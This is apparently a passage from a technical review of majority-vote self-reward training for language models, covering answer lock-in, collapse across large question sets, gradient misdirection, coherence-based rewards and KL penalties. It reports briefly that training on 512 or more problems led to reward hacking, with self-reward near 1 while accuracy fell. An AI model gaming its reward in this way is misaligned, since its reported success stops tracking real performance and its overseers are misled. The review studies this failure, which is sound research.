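In one of their examples, three answers compete in groups of eight and the third starts at 20%. Spillover favours answer 2, so answer 1 needs a lead of 0.084 in log probability, or about 41.7% against 38.3%, for an even chance of winning. If the two start level and the step size η is 0.01, the formula gives answer 2 a 96% chance, and a smaller step would raise it. So the starting favourite can lose even without noise when answers share parameters. The convergence theorem in the previous section excludes this case by giving every answer its own probability to adjust.

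An answer that starts behind can also win. In another constructed example, four answers start at 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15. As the fourth loses votes, the kernel turns part of that loss into a gain for the third, which overtakes both leaders and wins 90% of 4,000 runs. Developers can spot such cases in advance by following the average updates with the leaders kept tied and checking whether any other answer passes them.

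### Forecasts made before training

To test the theory, Hwang and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult ten-option multiple-choice questions. They chose 500 questions for each of three models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, all instruction-tuned), including some where the top letters were close and some where one was clearly ahead. The model answers with one letter, so the ten letter scores can be read directly. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. In most runs they trained on a single question until one letter's probability reached 0.95.

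Before training, they computed the kernel for each question and simulated 2,000 runs with the kernel held at its starting value. They also stored digital fingerprints of the predictions, tests and code so that any later change could be detected. The baseline was a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. Its inputs were the gap between the leading answers, the largest probability and the entropy of the starting distribution. Unlike the simulation, it was fitted to the training outcomes.

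The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The table covers runs with step sizes between 0.01 and 0.3 whose outcome was uncertain in the simulation.

| Runs | Number | Simulation | Refitted logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, five settings | 2,002 | 0.149 | 0.224 |
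| Llama-3.2-1B, two settings | 917 | 0.143 | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 418 | 0.117 | 0.183 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AdamW optimiser | 600 | 0.159 | 0.216 |

The logistic model does only slightly better than chance on most of these runs, even though it was fitted to outcomes. The simulation's advantage comes from the kernel, which the logistic model lacks.

The simulation is better at ranking outcomes than at predicting their exact probabilities. A calibration slope of 1 means that predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious. The slopes were 0.84 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.80 for Llama and 1.56 for Qwen2.5-7B, and none met the requirement of falling reliably between 0.8 and 1.25.

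The simple law without spillover failed its test, with a slope of 0.08. It fit the outcomes only with step sizes 12 to 40 times larger than the real ones. Hwang and colleagues added the tests of the simulation after seeing this failure, but before training the runs they used to judge the simulation. On runs that passed the advance check for a third contender, the formula with spillover nearly matched the simulation, with a Brier score about 0.002 worse. On runs that failed the check and had three or more close letters, a letter other than the two leaders won 31% to 61% of the time.

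Chance also corrected some wrong majorities. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. On those questions, the runner-up won 19% of runs with groups of four, 15% with groups of eight and 12% with groups of 32. Larger groups reduce the noise, so a wrong leader is less likely to lose, but the same noise can also make a correct leader lose.

The method applies only to single-token answers from a fixed list. In a mathematics problem, the answer follows hundreds of tokens of reasoning, and many responses lead to the same answer, so there is no short list of scores to measure. The training also left out clipping and the KL penalty, which many real runs use.

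### Do locked-in answers ever change?

Hwang and colleagues tested whether locked-in answers change by continuing to train 14 sets of 64 questions for 300 steps, once with each of two optimisers. This gave 1,792 decided questions, and no other answer later overtook the winner in any of them.

A calculation suggests why. Suppose one answer has 95% of the probability and a single rival has the other 5%. The rival wins a vote of eight only about once in 5,000 groups, while two thirds of the groups are unanimous and change nothing. The gap between the two scores is 2.9, and one win for the rival at η = 0.1 narrows it by at most 0.05. To close the gap, the rival would need dozens of wins without the leader regaining ground, which no realistic run would produce.

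In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) looked for the same irreversibility in mathematics problems with full written solutions. They tracked each problem through majority-vote training, with 64 responses per vote. The "Correct-Answer Extinction Window" is their term for a short period early in training when the correct answer is in the minority but still competitive, before the vote suppresses it.

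Their warning signal is the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, which can be measured without labels. In their runs it peaked while the votes were unsettled, then fell before accuracy visibly dropped. The votes stayed unsettled for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and settled sooner on the harder AIME problems. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it collapsed.

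A falling flip rate means only that the votes have settled, whether on right or wrong answers. Lin and colleagues also report that, on Llama's MATH-500 problems that ended up wrong or worse than before, the correct answer won 58% of the early votes and almost none in the final third. Some decline was inevitable because they selected the problems by final outcome. The 58% is more informative because it means that the correct answer led at first on many of these problems.

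The table gives the percentage accuracy of a single response before and after ordinary majority-vote training. The last two rows give the share of problems that Lin and colleagues classify as degraded by training or newly learned.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4.7 → 13.3 | 18.1 → 20.0 | 3.3 → 36.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 6.4 → 15.6 | 1.8 → 33.3 |
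| AMC | 20.6 → 31.3 | 43.6 → 52.4 | 19.3 → 71.4 |
| MATH-500 | 43.9 → 52.1 | 77.2 → 81.0 | 52.9 → 89.1 |
| MATH-500, degraded | 53.8 | 13.8 | 0.8 |
| MATH-500, newly learned | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The reported shares of degraded problems are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Llama's degraded problems lost 63 points of accuracy on average, so if they made up 53.8% of the benchmark, they would lower its average by 34 points. Only the newly learned problems, 0.2% of the benchmark, gained accuracy on average, and another group lost 31 points. Yet accuracy on the whole benchmark rose by 8 points. Lin and colleagues also give the same share as over 60% in another passage. They may well be right that more problems got worse than were newly learned, but the extent of the degradation is uncertain.

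Lin and colleagues found that degraded problems rarely recovered, a weaker result than in the multiple-choice runs, where no reversals occurred. They argue that a wrong answer locks in once it holds more than half of the samples. By the lock-in law, that threshold seems too low. With two answers at 51% and 49%, groups of eight and η = 0.1, the runner-up still wins about 40% of the time. This leaves some room to act after a wrong answer takes the lead, and they propose a training method that intervenes while the votes are still changing.

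### Questions that settle together

A model normally trains on many questions at once, and these questions share parameters, just as the answers to one question do. Hwang and colleagues trained on sets of 2 to 64 questions. A question's own votes supplied 80% of the total push on its gap in sets of 2, but only 8% in sets of 64, where the other questions supplied the rest.

Sharing made the answer that started in the lead win less often. In sets of 64, it won 68% of the questions, compared with 83% without sharing. The simulation had predicted 67%, and it also predicted which letters would gain or lose wins, with a correlation of 0.97. Questions trained together settled on the same letter more often than questions trained separately.

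Training on larger sets of problems can make a model collapse onto one answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues found that small datasets change a model's behaviour only locally. According to Ding's *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues' training was stable with up to 128 problems, but 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking.

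Ding explains this with a model of N questions, each with two possible answers, + and −. Question i has the score z_i = u_i + λ·v, where u_i belongs to that question alone, v is shared by all, and λ sets how strongly v affects each score. For votes of three, the average update to a question with probability p for + is F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1). Over time, the scores then change at the rate

(η/N)·F(z_i) + η·λ²·(average of F over all questions).

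Only one of every N question updates involves a given question, so that question's own term shrinks as N grows. Every question updates the shared parameter, so the shared term doesn't shrink.

If half the questions lean towards + and half towards −, their pushes on v cancel. Suppose chance then moves every question slightly towards +. The questions leaning + now push harder and those leaning − push less, so the shift grows as long as p is between about 0.21 and 0.79. Outside that range, the shift dies out because questions near certainty push only weakly. With more questions, each takes longer to leave the range, so the shared shift has more time to grow.

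Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of questions,

N_c ≈ 2.6 / ( λ²·ln(F*/F₀) ),

where F₀ is the size of the starting update, F* = 0.096 is its largest possible value, and 2.6 is a constant that Ding fitted to simulations. If every question starts with a 62% preference and λ = 0.1, the formula gives about 510, close to the simulated threshold of 536. Above it, self-reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every question received the same answer. Below it, the questions settled separately and accuracy stayed near 80%.

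Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to identify which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. When Ding built the network so that no update could push all answers the same way, it never collapsed. Restoring this shared push caused collapses, which became more frequent as the push grew stronger. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the forecasts were poor. Predictions from the starting kernel were right 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been safe under the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

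One reason is that the kernel changed during training in some of Ding's networks. In the LoRA experiments it changed little until the model had settled on an answer, which probably helps explain why Hwang and colleagues' forecasts were more accurate. Ding did not test pretrained language models, and Hwang and colleagues' largest sets had only 64 questions, well below the size at which He, Zuo and colleagues saw collapse.

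## How can self-reward do better than the starting majority vote?

A model trained on only one question with a majority-vote reward settles on the answer that was most common at the start, except when a close runner-up occasionally wins by chance. If every question were trained separately, accuracy would therefore end near the share of questions for which the untrained model's most likely answer was correct. This share is the single-question benchmark, and it can be estimated by a majority vote over many samples from the untrained model.

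Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning with majority-vote rewards in *TTRL*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 500 questions of MATH-500 for ten passes, with 64 responses in each vote, and the accuracy of a single response rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 66.4% to 85.2% in the same experiment. A single response from the trained model was therefore 17 points more accurate than the starting vote, a difference of 85 questions, which is far more than luck could explain.

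The model trained on the test questions without seeing their answers, so its score shows how well it does on questions it has practised, not on new ones. Zuo and colleagues also found gains on benchmarks the models had not trained on. On GPQA, however, the same method lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 29.1% to 27.7%, close to the level of guessing.

Zuo and colleagues suggest that the labels improve during training because each vote uses the current, better model. This can't explain the improvement if each question is treated alone, because training on the winning answer increases its share and a new vote picks it again. Something else must have raised the share of the correct answer on questions where it was in the minority. A better self-reward than a vote could do this one question at a time, but with a vote, the increase has to come from training on other questions.

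### Rewards that can favour a minority answer

Zhang and colleagues designed a self-reward called CoVo that scores a solution by its intermediate steps and ignores how common its final answer is. After each step, they compute how likely the model would be to give each candidate answer if it had to answer at that point. In correct solutions, the final answer tended to become the most likely candidate early and remain so, while in incorrect ones the most likely candidate tended to change more. CoVo measures this with two quantities. Consistency is the share of steps at which the solution's final answer is the most likely candidate. Volatility is the position of the last step at which another candidate was more likely, as a fraction of the solution's length.

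CoVo averages over all the responses that give the same answer, so a larger group gets no advantage. Suppose six of ten responses give a wrong answer with consistency 0.4, and four give the correct answer with consistency 0.8. A majority vote rewards the six wrong responses, but CoVo gives each correct response about twice the reward of each wrong one.

Volatility affects the reward less than the method's name suggests. Each response contributes a vector whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. The reward is the length of the vectors' sum divided by the number of vectors. If all the responses in a group have the same volatility, the angle doesn't affect the reward. Because volatility lies between 0 and 1, differences in volatility within a group can lower the reward by at most about 12%.

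The gains over majority voting were tiny. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on MATH-500 after CoVo training and 67.8% after majority-vote training, a difference of two questions. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the difference was one question. These results don't show that the reward often leads a model to a correct minority answer. By the covariance argument, any such reward helps on a question only if it scores correct responses higher than wrong ones, but a confidently mistaken model may reach its wrong answer through steady reasoning.

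Two other proposals use different signals from the same samples. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses token confidence, the negative average log-probability of the top few candidates for the next token. With two candidates, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.3, and an even split gives 0.7. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives positive labels only where agreement is strong and adds negative labels that rule answers out. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks answers with external tools. This may well be the most effective remedy, but it is no longer pure self-reward because it uses outside information.

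Du and colleagues prove that a majority-vote reward carries no more information about a response's true reward than the response itself does. If correctness is a fixed function of the response, this inequality holds for every reward, including a verified one, so it isn't an argument for richer signals. It also doesn't show that the information a vote discards would have identified the correct answer.

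### How questions can correct one another

Formulas for the error of a vote, such as that of Wang and colleagues, treat each question separately. The data-processing inequality rules out gains only when a model trains on nothing but its own output, and unlabelled questions are outside data. They contain no answers, but they can reveal which of the model's habits work on many problems and which appear on only one.

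Ding's two-answer model of collapse, in which every question's score includes a shared term λ·v, can also illustrate a gain. Let + be the answer that a sound method gives, and − a mistake specific to that question. Suppose the model starts with a 70% preference for + on 70% of the questions and a 30% preference for + on the rest. The single-question benchmark is 70%.

With votes of three, Ding's formula gives a question's own update as 0.084 for the first group and −0.084 for the second. The average over all questions is 0.034, so the shared parameter moves towards +. In a set of N questions, for each question on which the mistake leads, the question's own votes contribute −0.084/N to the update and the shared parameter contributes λ² × 0.034. The shared contribution is larger once N exceeds 2.5/λ², which is 250 questions for λ = 0.1. With many more questions than that, the correct answer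 overtakes the mistake on every question, and accuracy approaches 100%.

The evidence that a question's majority was wrong came from the other questions, where the sound method usually won, and not from that question's own votes. This works only because the correct answers share a direction in the model's parameters and the mistakes don't. Whether that holds for a real language model has to be tested.

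### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues measure this by comparing whole updates instead of single questions. In one GRPO step, the model answers a batch of B questions. Each response has a gradient, the direction to move the parameters to make that response more likely. The update is the sum of these gradients, each multiplied by its response's advantage. A vote and a verified reward agree on every question whose majority answer is correct, so the two updates differ only because of the questions whose majority answer is wrong.

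Write g for the update from verified rewards and m for the update from majority votes. Any vector can be split into a part along g and a part at right angles to it:

m = (1 − β)·g + e.

The shrinkage β is the fraction of the verified update that is missing from the vote-based update, and the ratio R = |e|/|g| measures misdirection. As long as β is below 1, shrinkage only shortens the step, much like a lower learning rate. Misdirection changes the step's direction, and the cosine of the angle between the verified and vote-based updates is (1 − β)/√((1 − β)² + R²).

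Whether misdirection survives depends on how vectors add up. The squared length of a sum equals the sum of the squared lengths plus the inner products of all pairs. For B vectors with root-mean-square length s, let ρ be the average inner product of two different vectors as a fraction of s². Then

|sum|² = B·s²·(1 + (B − 1)·ρ).

If ρ is zero, the sum grows as √B, like a random walk. If ρ is positive, the sum eventually grows in proportion to B. Wilson and colleagues call ρ the coherence of the vectors. Suppose that a share ε of the questions has a wrong label. Applying the formula to their εB errors and to the B verified gradients, and dividing, gives

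R² = ε · (s_e²/s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)·ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)·ρ_g),

where e marks the errors and g the verified signal.

Suppose 30% of the labels for 256 questions are wrong and the errors are the same length as the signal. If the error coherence is 0.0004 and the signal coherence is 0.022, R² is 0.3 × 1.03/6.61 = 0.047, so R is about 0.22. The vote's update then points about 12 degrees away from the verified update. If the error coherence is 0.045 instead, R is 0.45, and larger batches barely reduce it.

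| Questions in the batch | Misdirection, error coherence 0.0004 | Misdirection, error coherence 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited | 0.04 | 0.43 |

For unlimited batches, R approaches ε·(s_e/s_g)·√(ρ_e/ρ_g). The values 0.0004 and 0.022 come from Qwen3-4B-Base, while 0.045 is typical of artificial errors in a smaller model. The table therefore illustrates the mechanism and doesn't describe a single system.

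### Measurements on five models

Two verified updates from different questions don't point in exactly the same direction, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions into halves and measured how well a vote-based update from one half agreed with a verified update from the other. They used the agreement between two verified updates as the baseline. They also estimated what the cosine similarity would be with unlimited questions, by dividing out the noise within each kind of update.

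| Model | Verified against verified | Vote against verified | Estimate for unlimited questions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

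A true cosine can't exceed 1, so the values above 1 reflect sampling error. On all five models, the average vote-based update was indistinguishable in direction from the average verified update. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors had a coherence between 0.0002 and 0.0004, no higher than with a purely random reward. The verified gradients had a coherence of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.0066 on the rest.

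The vote and verified updates can share a direction for reasons other than the vote picking correct answers. A response without a readable final answer earned zero under both rewards, and early in training a third of the responses had none, so both rewards teach the model to finish with a readable answer. The comparison also left out 92 of 256 questions on which every response had the same verified reward. Including them raised the vote update's length from 1.14 to 1.62 times that of the verified update, and the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75. By Pythagoras, the part along the verified update rose from about 1.06 to 1.44. This increase can only come from questions that the model answered wrongly in all 16 attempts, so some of the shared direction must be a general habit that helps whether or not the rewarded answer is right.

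To separate the rate of errors from their structure, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the verified rewards of Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. They either flipped a share of the rewards at random or flipped the same share using one rule for every question, choosing the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses.

| Reward | Responses with a wrong reward | Error coherence | Estimated cosine with the verified update |
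|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9.8% | 0.0008 | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 0.0012 | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 0.0002 | 1.04 |
| Flips by the shared rule | 9.7% | 0.048 | 0.77 |
| Flips by the shared rule | 20.4% | 0.043 | 0.29 |
| Flips by the shared rule | 31.4% | 0.042 | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| Separately trained reward model | not applicable | 0.054 | 0.98 |
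| Length of the response | not applicable | 0.014 | −0.42 |

Random flips don't change the direction of the expected update, which agrees with Rad and colleagues' result that random grading errors slow training without changing where it ends. If each reward r, either 0 or 1, flips with probability ε, its expected value becomes (1 − 2ε)·r + ε. Subtracting the group average removes the constant ε, so the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the update from verified rewards. With 30% of rewards flipped, it is 40% as long.

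The shared rule did more damage than misdirection alone would. A negative cosine requires β to exceed 1, so the errors pushed backwards along the verified direction as well as sideways. What the errors have in common matters as much as how coherent they are, since the reward model's errors were more coherent than the length reward's, yet its update stayed close to the verified one.

### Questions with a wrong majority

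A wrong label does little harm if it barely affects the model's output on its own question. Wilson and colleagues found that, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for only 0.09–0.83% of the change in the model's output on that question. Hwang and colleagues had found 8% in sets of 64. Wilson and colleagues' measure grows a hundredfold when the step grows tenfold, so it behaves like a squared distance. Taking square roots turns their range into roughly 3–9% of the distance moved, which is compatible with the 8% figure.

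In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer and at least one correct response. On 82% of them, the vote-based update still raised the expected verified reward. This is a first-order calculation for a single small step, so it shows that the correct answer was gaining probability but doesn't show that it would overtake the wrong one.

The stronger test uses questions that the model didn't train on, because it can't have learned from its own votes on them. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DeepScaleR, a set of 29,000 mathematics problems, with new questions at every step. They evaluated it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which appear in DeepScaleR. The untrained model's majority vote over 64 samples was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 training steps, the majority vote was right on 13 of those 66, or 19.7%.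 Resampling alone corrects a wrong majority about 7.3% of the time, so the rate was nearly three times what chance would give. Only 3 of the 68 correct majorities became wrong.

This is direct evidence that majority-vote training can beat the single-question benchmark. It comes from one model and a few dozen problems, and the 95% interval for the 19.7% is 10.6% to 28.8%. Qwen models are also known to improve under rewards unrelated to correctness, so similar tests on other model families would be valuable.

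### Verified reward still ends ahead

Wilson and colleagues repeated the training with verified rewards, using the same questions in the same order. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of the vote over 64 samples started at 74.7%. After 20 steps it had reached 77.2% with majority-vote training and 84.5% with verified rewards, a gain about four times as large. Single-response accuracy rose by almost the same amount in the two runs, 23.7 and 26.2 points. Most of what majority-vote training achieved was therefore ordinary sharpening, which brings a single response closer to the vote.

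It isn't clear why the runs separate if their updates agree. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap in an earlier comparison at step 10. The errors of different steps are slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for verified gradients. Over nine steps, the accumulated error grew slightly faster than it would in a random walk. A small, persistent bias could add up over a long run.

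Labels also have to come from the current model. When Wilson and colleagues relabelled the responses at step 20 with the untrained model's majority answers, 33% of the labels were correct, compared with 35% of the current model's labels. Yet the old labels delivered only 63% of the verified update, compared with 98% for the current ones. This gives some support to Zuo and colleagues' emphasis on fresh votes, although the benefit doesn't come from more accurate labels.

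Results from other groups are consistent with this. In six comparisons that Wilson and colleagues compiled, models trained on their own current votes recovered between 55% and 100% of the gain from verified rewards. The TTRL models recovered about 110%, but they had trained on the test questions, unlike the models trained on verified rewards.

### Coherence between answers

Gradients combine many questions without ever comparing their answers. A model can also make the comparison explicitly, by reading its answers to other questions before it answers a new one. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, develop a theory of self-improvement from this idea. For a list of questions with one answer each, they define coherence as

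χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …,

where each term is the probability of an answer when the model has already seen the earlier questions and answers. The value −χ is roughly the number of bits it takes to write the answers down using the model's predictions as a code, so coherent answers are easy to compress.

In their example, a model has to guess which sauce someone uses for burgers and which for fries. It gives probability 0.30 to mayonnaise for both and 0.175 to each of four other pairs, which combine mustard or another sauce on the burger with ketchup or another sauce on the fries. For each food alone, mayonnaise has probability 0.30 and each alternative 0.35, so a vote on either question never picks mayonnaise. But mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair, because it has the highest joint probability.

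The same example shows that coherent answers can be less accurate. If the model's probabilities are right, both answers in the coherent pair are correct 30% of the time, compared with 17.5% for any other pair. But each answer in the coherent pair is correct only 30% of the time, compared with 35% for answers chosen by separate votes, and benchmarks score answers individually. On average, a perfectly consistent probabilistic model can't do better than choosing its most likely answer to each question, because those choices already take all the other questions into account. Coherence can improve accuracy only because real models aren't perfectly consistent, and showing them related answers helps them use knowledge they otherwise wouldn't.

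Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling to find coherent answers. The algorithm picks a question at random, draws a new answer to it given the current answers to all the others, and repeats. They show that a debate between two copies of a model is the same procedure with two prompts, one for each side.

Their accuracy guarantee assumes that N of the questions have known answers. The method chooses the list of answers with the highest accuracy on these N, minus a penalty that grows as coherence falls. With probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy over all questions is then at least

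1 − √( (2G + 2·log₂(1/δ)) / N ), with G = −2χ* + log₂ e,

where χ* is the coherence of the correct answers. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, 1,000 labelled draws from them and δ = 0.05. If the correct answers cost 0.01 bits each, which means that the model finds each one about 99.3% likely given the others, the guarantee is 77%. If they cost one bit each, the formula gives a negative number, and the guarantee becomes meaningful only with more than about 4,000 labelled draws. The bound is therefore useful only when the model already nearly knows the answers.

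A further theorem (5.5) states that a similar lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the distribution that produced the data. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the best available starting point. The theory makes several assumptions:

- The order in which the model sees the questions must not change the total probability. This holds exactly for Bayesian inference but only approximately for prompts and fine-tuning.
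- In Theorem 5.5, δ must be far smaller than the probability that the model gives to the whole list of correct answers. With 1,000 questions at one bit each, that probability is 2^−1000.
- Training without any labels has to be equivalent to training with them, because the pretrained model has already absorbed similar data. Qiu and colleagues offer this as a conjecture with a heuristic argument.

They also point out that the method with the best lower bound may not be the most accurate, and they haven't compared coherence with other penalties.

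Qiu and colleagues ran small experiments in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered sets of 100 GSM8K questions over 40 rounds of Gibbs sampling. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, and on separate questions from about 30% to 40%. The starting figure is the accuracy of the model's initial answers, not of a majority vote, so the gain doesn't establish that coherence beats the single-question benchmark. Accuracy peaked partway through, with each run's best round averaging 45.9%. Early versions sometimes collapsed onto a few answers until the researchers mixed in samples from the starting prompt.

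Another experiment bears more directly on whether comparing answers adds information. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to check the mathematics, gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it saw each solution alone. But the honest groups scored higher when Qiu and colleagues measured how much the solutions in each group helped to predict one another. These errors were deliberate, and it isn't known whether models' ordinary mistakes would stand out in the same way.

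### When a student can beat its labels

An older theorem gives precise conditions under which a model can become more accurate than the labels it learns from. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers, which sort inputs such as images into a fixed set of classes. A first classifier labels the unlabelled inputs, with some mistakes. A student classifier then trains to match these labels and to give the same label to similar inputs, such as slightly altered versions of one image.

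The theorem assumes two properties of the data. Separation means that inputs from different classes are rarely similar. Expansion means that, within a class, any small enough set of inputs has a neighbourhood at least c times its size, for some c above 1. The neighbourhood contains the set and any inputs similar to those in it.

Suppose the first classifier mislabels 10% of a class and c is 5. The mislabelled inputs and their neighbours then make up at least 50% of the class, so at least 40% of the class consists of correctly labelled neighbours. A student that treats similar inputs alike gives the whole neighbourhood one label. The wrong label would contradict at least 40% of the class's training labels and the correct one only 10%, so the student fits the labels best by choosing the correct one. In general, there are at least c − 1 times as many correctly labelled neighbours as mislabelled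 inputs.

Language models satisfy these conditions only loosely. Changing one number in a mathematics problem usually changes the answer, so similar questions share a method but not a label. Majority-vote training also doesn't explicitly require the model to treat similar questions similarly, and relies on shared parameters for this. The theorem of Wei and colleagues is therefore an analogy for language models, not a guarantee. By the same reasoning, questions should fail to help each other when the model makes the same mistake on every question of a certain kind. The mislabelled questions then have few correctly labelled neighbours, and the student learns the mistake.

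### Why some questions lock in and others recover

The apparent conflict between the lock-in experiments and the gains across questions comes from a difference in training. Hwang and colleagues trained on one question, or on sets of up to 64, until the answers settled. Wilson and colleagues' main experiment used 256 new questions at each of its 26 steps, 6,656 in all, so no question was trained on long enough for its own wrong votes to accumulate.

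The formula for misdirection gives a rough idea of the difference. If a question produced the same gradients on every pass, repeating it would multiply its error and its signal equally, so B would count only distinct questions. With 30% wrong labels and the coherence values of Qwen3-4B-Base, misdirection would then be 0.43 for 30 questions and 0.06 for 6,656. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes over the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and only 10 over MATH-500, so the AIME runs are closer to the lock-in setting. Their model's single-response accuracy on AIME still rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, but this alone doesn't show whether the model beat the starting vote.

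Help from other questions also has to come while the correct answer still has a reasonable share of the model's samples, because in the experiments of Hwang and colleagues, questions trained together never reversed one another's locked-in answers.

Large sets can still lead to collapse, as He, Zuo and colleagues saw with 512 or more problems. In Ding's model, the cause is the same shared push that produced a gain earlier in this section. That push makes the model more accurate when + stands for a sound method, but when + stands for an answer that is right on half the questions, it drives the model to give that answer to every question.

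Self-reward therefore fails when mistakes on different questions share a direction in the model's parameters. This seems more likely in multiple-choice tests, where a preference for one letter affects every question, than in mathematics with free-form answers, where the wrong number for one problem is unrelated to the next problem. It should also happen when a misconception is widespread in the training data or the reward favours a style, such as short responses.

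Initially unrelated errors may also become related during training. Wilson and colleagues found that error coherence stayed near the random level at steps 10 and 20, but they didn't analyse the later stage, when the majority-vote model's output became much more random. Measuring error coherence also requires some correct answers, since the error is the difference from the verified update. A developer could label a sample of a few hundred questions, about as many as most of the five-model comparisons used. Without such a sample, developers have no direct way to tell during training whether updates from different questions are correcting one another's errors or spreading the same mistake.

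## Can self-rewarded training stop before it collapses onto one answer?

Chen and colleagues prove that the answer the model favours at the start ends up with all the probability, but their theorem assumes a KL penalty measured against the current model. Such a penalty limits only the drift since the previous round. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that resetting the reference after every round gives the same result as a single optimisation against the original reference with a rescaled penalty. With an unchanging reward, ten rounds at β = 2 equal one round at β = 0.2, so the effective penalty weakens as training goes on. If the penalty is measured against the base model throughout, training can end with the probability still spread over several answers.

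### A penalty tied to the base model

Suppose that the reward in each round is the log-probability under the current model π_t, while the penalty always refers to the base model π_0. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty then gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(log π_t(y)/β) = π_0(y) · π_t(y)^(1/β).

If π_t is the base model's power distribution with exponent a, the next model is also a power distribution, with exponent

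a(next) = 1 + a/β.

If the exponent a stays the same from one round to the next, then a = 1 + a/β, so a = β/(β − 1). Each round divides the distance to this value by β, so the exponent approaches it only if β is above 1. With β = 2, the exponents run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and converge to 2, and with β = 1.25 they converge to 5. With β = 1, the exponent grows by 1 every round, and with β = 1/3 it runs 1, 4, 13, 40. These figures are calculated for exact updates, not measured in experiments.

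The boundary at β = 1 becomes clearer if we combine the reward and the penalty into one objective:

(β − 1) · H(π) + β · (average of log π_0),

where H(π) is the entropy of the model being trained. Above β = 1, the objective favours entropy, and the optimum spreads probability over many responses. Below it, the objective penalises entropy, and the best model always returns the base model's likeliest response.

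Whether the exponent stops growing depends on what the reward and the penalty each refer to.

| Reward is the log-probability under | Penalty refers to | Exponent after t rounds | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | Current model | (1 + 1/β)^t | Likeliest response |
| Base model | Current model | 1 + t/β | Likeliest response |
| Current model | Base model | 1 + a/β, where a is the previous exponent | Exponent β/(β − 1) if β is above 1, otherwise the likeliest response |
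| Base model | Base model | 1 + 1/β | Exponent 1 + 1/β |

The last row is the fixed power distribution derived earlier, which *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) shows is the only optimum. The penalty is still necessary. When Mittal and colleagues train on the base model's log-probability with β = 0, the target is the most likely response, as in beam search.

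With a refreshed reward and a base penalty at β = 2, three responses that start with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 end at 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. At β = 1.25, they end at 0.62, 0.32 and 0.06. The exponent is sensitive to β near the boundary, reaching 21 at β = 1.05. β is also easy to set wrongly because the right value depends on which model supplies the reward. An exponent of 4 requires β = 1/3 if the reward comes from the base model, but β = 4/3 if it comes from the current one.

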